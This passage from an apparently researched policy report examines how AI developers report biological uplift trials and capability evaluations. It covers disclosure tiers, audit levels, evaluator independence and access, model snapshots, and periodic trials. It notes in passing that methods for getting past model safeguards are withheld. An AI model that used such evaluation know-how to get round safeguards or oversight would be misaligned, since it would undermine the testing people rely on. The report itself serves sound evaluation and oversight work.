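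Individual tests met fewer of the criteria than this combined total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

A test's format can affect what readers conclude from the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio, which built the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation on which format to use. But OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier format might conceal a difference between the models.

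Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. (The comparison is imperfect, because on the virology test the experts had answered the harder format.)

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, although they discussed their disagreements and invited the companies to comment. They examined three reports from a single season, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. They left out uplift trials, so their scores don't show how well companies report them. Uplift trials have more details to omit because they involve people.

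### What needs to stay private

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full scoring guide for a weapons plan would list the steps that matter most, and participants' best answers could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, also warns of attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a way of misusing AI that they had not considered.

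Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details, since the prompts and software that get the best results from a model may be valuable to competitors. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that outside evaluators have secrets to protect too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives a scientific reason to keep test questions private, which is that developers may train later models on published questions and make the test useless.

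The Frontier Model Forum, drawing on discussions among its member companies, sorts information into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. Its public tier includes participants' backgrounds, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and limitations such as low statistical power. The industry's own guidelines therefore usually allow companies to publish much of what a reader needs.

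The same document recommends that the in-depth methods of uplift studies be kept private or within trusted networks. "In-depth methods" is too broad a category, because it could include both a dangerous task and a harmless time limit. It would be better to decide whether to publish each detail separately.

| Detail | Who could see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, time limits, participants' backgrounds, exclusions, averages, intervals, and the pass mark with its date | Everyone | Of almost no practical use to an attacker |
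| Model version and which safeguards were on | Usually everyone | May need to wait if it would expose an unfixed weakness |
| Full task, scoring guide, participants' plans and conversations | Trusted experts | Could help someone make a weapon |
| Exact prompts and custom tools | Trusted experts | Could help attackers or competitors |
| Working methods for getting past safeguards | The developer and relevant government bodies | Could help attackers until the developer fixes the weakness |

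Once a company has published an alarming ratio, adding the sample size and the interval tells an attacker almost nothing more. A company might object that any number draws attention to the danger, but this is a reasonable argument only against publishing the ratio itself.

Whether disclosure should depend on the result is harder to decide. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit harm, since a test that a model failed is less useful to an attacker, but it makes alarming results harder to check than reassuring ones.

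Ho and Berg doubt that safety explains every omission. In its Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic used a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a threshold for significant risk but didn't define the term, which it could have done in a sentence without helping anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg guessed that it might mean the gain divided by the AI arm's score. By that definition, an AI arm that scores 5 times as high as the control arm has a raw uplift of (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. Anthropic's other threshold for significant risk was a ratio of 5, so the guess is probably right and the two thresholds are equivalent.

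Anthropic attracted this criticism partly because it had published more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found no clear risk thresholds for individual tests in the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. A company that gives no threshold avoids questions about how it chose one, which perversely rewards publishing less.

Reporting also takes time, but many of STREAM's sample answers to its own criteria needed only a few sentences.

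### Checking, reanalysing and repeating a trial

With only a published report, an outsider can check whether its numbers and claims are consistent with each other. For example, Paskov and colleagues give their participation rate as 32.08%, but 16 of 53 is 30.2%. The error is unimportant, and readers can find it because the paper includes both counts.

A typical system card allows only some of this checking. A reader of the Claude Opus 4 card can confirm that 63% is about 2.5 times 25%, but can't calculate a reliable interval for that ratio because the card doesn't define its "±" figures.

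Reanalysis requires data from individual participants, not just the group averages in a system card. OpenAI released such data for its GPT-4 study, and Active Site's records allowed other researchers to trace many of the cloning failures to unworkable plans. For a trial with 20 participants, a company could publish 20 scores, each labelled with the participant's arm. Outsiders could then calculate their own intervals and see how much the result depended on a few people or on the choice of pass mark. The list would contain no names or biology, but outsiders would need access to the plans themselves to check the grading.

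An outsider would need the task, the scoring guide, the same model version and a new group of participants to repeat a trial. A system card for a weapons-planning trial normally provides none of these, and much of the missing material is hazardous. STREAM acknowledges that even a very detailed report may not make replication possible, because the company may have used a private version of the model. An outsider could still run a similar trial with the public product and a different task, but if the results disagreed, nobody could tell whether the original trial was wrong or whether the new task, model version or participants had caused the difference.

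## Proposed remedies and what each would fix

Even if a developer reported every detail on the *STREAM (ChemBio)* list, outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's choices and might be unable to use the model it tested. Other proposals would change who controls a trial, how much access outsiders get, or how long a tested model stays available. Most were written with benchmarks and expert testing in mind, so they need some adjustment to fit a trial with human participants.

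### Rules for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Several of its rules limit the developer's influence and so address the problem of authorship. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published principles that explain how it applies the standard and goes beyond it.

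For some assessments, SecureBio asks the company to cover the costs, and for others it accepts no money. It always discloses the arrangement and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The company sees each report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but has no right to remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio also leaves out details that could help an attacker, and states whether anything it has removed affects the conclusions.

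Under these rules, the developer would not control an uplift trial's pass mark, analysis or headline. The medical evidence from Nejstgaard and colleagues suggests that this control matters more than who funds the trial.

SecureBio's principles have gaps. A company could call an embarrassing detail confidential, and the principles don't name anyone to settle the disagreement. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a company that dislikes the result can hire a different evaluator next time. SecureBio requests versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, but it can't demand them. If the developer refuses, SecureBio can only state in its report that its access was insufficient, which at least warns readers that the result may be too low.

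### Audit levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check companies' safety claims using confidential information. An auditor of an uplift trial might use internal records to check whether the company set the pass mark before it saw the scores, how many participants it excluded, and whether it had run other trials without publishing them. Readers cannot settle these questions from a public report, because the company decides what goes into it. Hazardous details could stay private, since the auditor would publish only the conclusions.

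The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly comment only on a particular system. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, so that auditors can see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so for now an audit could make it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome trial but could not rule it out.

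An audit's independence is also in doubt if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of these researchers work for organisations that already assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits.

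They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Such moves are common in a small field. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, the lead author of the desk study of novices, was at Scale AI when the study came out in February 2026 and has worked at OpenAI since June, according to the Hindustan Times. There is no sign that this affected the study, which criticised developers' safeguards. A cooling-off rule would remove the question of whether such a move influenced a study, but it would also discourage some of the few people who know how to run uplift trials.

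### Pooled industry funding

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They want to avoid what happened at the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

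Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would be $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so a $10 million contribution would pay for five trials like it.

Pooling companies' money prevents any one of them from rewarding or punishing an evaluator, but it doesn't remove the interests they share. If they would all prefer trials to find low uplift, an industry fund might favour proposals likely to find it. The Active Site trial is a partial example, since the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Keeping contributors off such boards would probably do more for a trial's independence than changing how the money reaches it.

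A fund also can't buy what a developer refuses to provide, such as a model without its safeguards or an old snapshot. But it could pay for larger trials, which would make the results more precise whoever ran them.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which looks like a large public alternative to developer-run testing. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The press reported the same figures, and *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies are contributing credits and model access rather than cash.

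According to the government's announcement, OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, as well as access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Up to two-thirds of the total therefore cannot be used to pay participants, graders or laboratory staff.

The announcement doesn't mention uplift trials or testing AI models. The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. The Hindustan Times describes a second objective, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government doesn't list this work among the laboratory's first tasks, but the laboratory may take it up later because its stated mission includes preventing biological threats.

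The laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. If it ran an uplift trial of GPT or Claude, the model's developer would also supply credits and perhaps technical support, so the trial would count as developer-partnered.

Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same funding package includes an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. This funding is more relevant because the institute evaluates advanced models. With public money, it doesn't need developers to pay for a trial, but it still needs their cooperation to test a model before release or without its safeguards.

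### Deeper access for outside testers

Better access would mainly address the difficulty with tools and settings. An outsider with only the public product has to guess which instructions and filters surround the model and cannot see what it would do without them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time. All three are often limited. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

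Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues suggest a level of access for each.

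| Level | Use of the model | Information | Corresponding phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step-changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

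This is their interpretation of the Code, and they expect the standards to change.

The levels don't fit uplift trials very well, because a trial needs only the simplest use of the model but the fullest information about it. Participants only ask questions and read answers, so AL1 would give them nearly all the access they need if the developer also supplied a version without safeguards. (A trial about stolen weights might be an exception, because a thief could retrain the model.) But the researchers would need much more information than AL1 offers, including the hidden instructions, tool settings and active filters.

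Time is the hardest part to provide. The longest category in the classification by Charnock and colleagues covers anything over 20 working days. Active Site's laboratory sessions took eight weeks, or about 40 working days, after months of preparation.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, reveal ways around the safeguards or misuse a safeguards-off model, and the developer's staff have to spend time preventing this. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and one staff member who coordinates the work. A trial with dozens of novices is harder to secure than an assessment by a few screened specialists, because every participant in the AI arm talks to the model. Supervised sessions on the researchers' own laptops would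 reduce the risk.

### A common set-up beside the developer's best one

Another remedy for the difficulty with tools is to test each model twice, once in the same plain set-up as every other model and once with the tools and settings that suit it best. ARC Prize already does this for its puzzle games.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends in its guide *Best Practice* that graders apply the same scoring rules to every model. Whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a prompt that works badly with a particular model reveals little about what that model can do. If evaluators adjust their prompts to get better results, they should record each change and its effect.

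OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends a similar level of disclosure, including the tools, harness, elicitation methods and available resources. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies agree on common methods for running public benchmarks and give their private tests to outside organisations, which could run them on many companies' models.

A benchmark is fairly easy to run twice, but an uplift trial needs another group of people for each set-up. Suppose researchers can recruit 60 participants and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the invented trial. With two arms of 30, the 95% interval for the difference between the AI and control arms is about 7.6 points either way. With three arms of 20, it widens to about 9.3 points, and the same margin applies to the difference between the two AI arms. If the better tools really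 added 9 points, the trial would therefore detect this only about half the time. The international network's guide doesn't address this problem, because it leaves out human uplift studies and refers readers to guidance from RAND.

Choosing the best set-up also takes knowledge that the developer usually has most of. Even the Los Alamos researchers and SecureBio received advice from OpenAI. An evaluator may underestimate the model by ignoring such advice, but following it gives the developer some influence over the result. Testing the plain set-up as well lets readers see how much difference the advice made. Neither set-up covers the tools that outsiders will build after the model's release.

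### Guaranteed snapshots

A developer could promise to keep one version of a model available to approved researchers for a fixed period, so that the model doesn't change during a trial. The promise would have to cover the hidden instructions, filters and tool settings as well as the weights, because changing the safeguards alone made a large difference to how often GPT-6.2 Astra refused. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to a model after newer versions replace it would let outsiders repeat an evaluation and make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. It would therefore also help with the problem of developers reporting on their own models.

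Developers can already supply fixed versions for shorter periods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Testing the final candidates reduces the risk that the public gets a model noticeably different from the one tested.

A trial with human participants would need a much longer guarantee. The Active Site paper came out 237 days after the first laboratory session. If another team had then taken a year to prepare a replication and run its own eight weeks of sessions, the models would have had to stay available for about 22 months after that first session. During that time, the developer would have to keep running an old model for a few researchers and protect any safeguards-off copy from theft.

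Researchers could also check that the snapshot had stayed fixed by asking it the same 50 harmless questions every week and counting the refusals. If it normally refuses 10% of them, the count should be about 5, and chance would usually move it by only 2 or 3. A count of 15 would be strong evidence of a change. This check would not detect a change that affected only topics outside the 50 questions.

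Even with a fixed model, the web and the control arm's search engines keep changing. More importantly, a snapshot of the model keeps an old result interpretable but doesn't make it apply to newer models.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a less demanding precaution against results going out of date. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend listing the conditions under which each finding holds and having the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. An uplift result might lapse when the developer loosens its filters or adds specialist software. This would stop companies from citing old results indefinitely, but somebody would have to notice the changes, and developers don't always announce them.

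### Regular trials that check the benchmarks

Luca Righetti, the METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, accepts that a rigorous trial for every new model may be infeasible. In his essay for METR, he proposes in-depth trials about twice a year, each with several models. Companies would continue to benchmark every model between trials, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. This would address the problem of changing models without delaying each release for a trial.

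Checking a benchmark this way means finding how its scores correspond to uplift. Suppose one trial finds a ratio of 1.2 with a model that scores 50 on the benchmark, and another finds 1.6 with a model that scores 70. If the relationship is linear, each benchmark point adds 0.02 to the ratio, so a new model that scores 80 should produce a ratio of about 1.8. The company can work this out within days.

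However, this estimate is less certain than the result of either trial it is based on. It equals 1.5 times the second ratio minus 0.5 times the first. If each ratio has a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of the estimate is √((1.5 × 0.2)² + (0.5 × 0.2)²) ≈ 0.32, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 2.4. The calculation also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the scores of any model tested in a trial, where the newest models will often be. Better tools or looser filters could also change the uplift without changing the benchmark score.

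The method fails if a developer trains its model on the benchmark's questions, because the score rises without a matching rise in ability. SecureBio tries to prevent this by forbidding companies to train on its tests and giving them only summary scores. It also keeps some questions private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest.

#### Cost, size and staff

Righetti doesn't consider money the main obstacle. He compares the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, and an estimated $0.4 million for the virology troubleshooting test. He suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government institutes could run the trials. He answers the objection that benchmarks are cheaper to rerun by arguing that models beat most of them within months, so researchers have to keep replacing them.

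He also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. This is true if everyone in the AI arm can choose among the models, as in the Active Site trial. But checking a benchmark requires knowing how much each model helps, and to measure that, researchers need a separate arm for each model and therefore more people.

A trial the size of Active Site's may also be too small. In Active Site's control arm, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% probability would take about 320 people per arm, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. A trial of Active Site's size would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting an increase of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.

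Righetti thinks the bottleneck is staff, especially people who can manage the daily operation of a large trial. He bases this mainly on his experience of one trial, and his essay also advertises jobs at Active Site. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the companies' point of view, also describes suitable experts as scarce. Regular funding might ease the shortage, because a team that knows another trial is coming has a reason to stay together.

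#### When a delayed trial is too late

Righetti's proposal depends on companies being able to correct mistakes. If a trial finds more uplift than expected after a model's release, the company can tighten the safeguards, provided the model runs on its own servers. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He acknowledges that this reasoning fails if a release cannot be reversed, the possible harm between trials is intolerable, or the next trial is too far away.

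For periods that require constant evidence, one proposal is a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. Researchers would have to compare each model's group with control participants from the same months, because search engines and people's skill with AI also change. Each comparison would then involve only part of the total sample, so the trial would need many more people to be equally precise about each model.

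### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessors can find problems that a company's own staff miss, but says external assessment complements internal testing and cannot replace it. It describes two ways to check a company's claims. Assessors can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, or they can test the same claims with their own methods.

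The Forum says repeating a test is most useful when a result is surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Anthropic's borderline result for Claude Opus 4 would be a good candidate. But the Forum adds that a replication may need a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to provide. It also notes that these assessments have no technical standards, so results from different assessors can be hard to compare.

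OpenAI has also expressed support for outside testing. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said that independent assessments protect against blind spots, and in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it recommended ways to design them.

As developers say, outsiders cannot replace in-house testing, but the more important disagreement is over who decides what information and access outsiders get. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and describes developers as bringing them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, this leaves both decisions to the developer. Under SecureBio's principles, the evaluator also judges whether its access was sufficient and tells the public if it was not. This modest requirement would not force a company to reveal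 anything confidential.

The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for outside assessments in the long run. Until someone does, many evaluators will depend on the companies they assess for money as well as access.

### The trade-off between independence and speed

An independent trial usually starts later, because the outside team has to negotiate for early access or wait for the public release. Its results are therefore more likely to be about a model that others have surpassed. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

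Running trials twice a year would limit this problem but not remove it. Active Site's paper appeared about six months after its last session. If every trial took that long to publish and a new one finished every six months, the latest published result would describe models that participants had last used 6 to 12 months earlier. Publishing within two months would reduce that range to 2 to 8 months.

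A permanent team could save more time by writing the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants before the developer finished the model. The 18 days that SecureBio had to assess GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for a prepared team to run a two-day planning trial, but not eight weeks of laboratory work. A rule that outside trials must finish before release could therefore lead researchers to use written tasks, which are weaker evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

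Whether speed or independence should come first depends on what happens if the quick result is wrong. If a model stays on the company's servers and already has strong safeguards, the company could release it after a fast trial and let an independent team check the result over the following months. A later trial of an open-weight model could still inform the public, but the release could not be undone, so the independent trial would have to come first, even if it delayed the release by several months.
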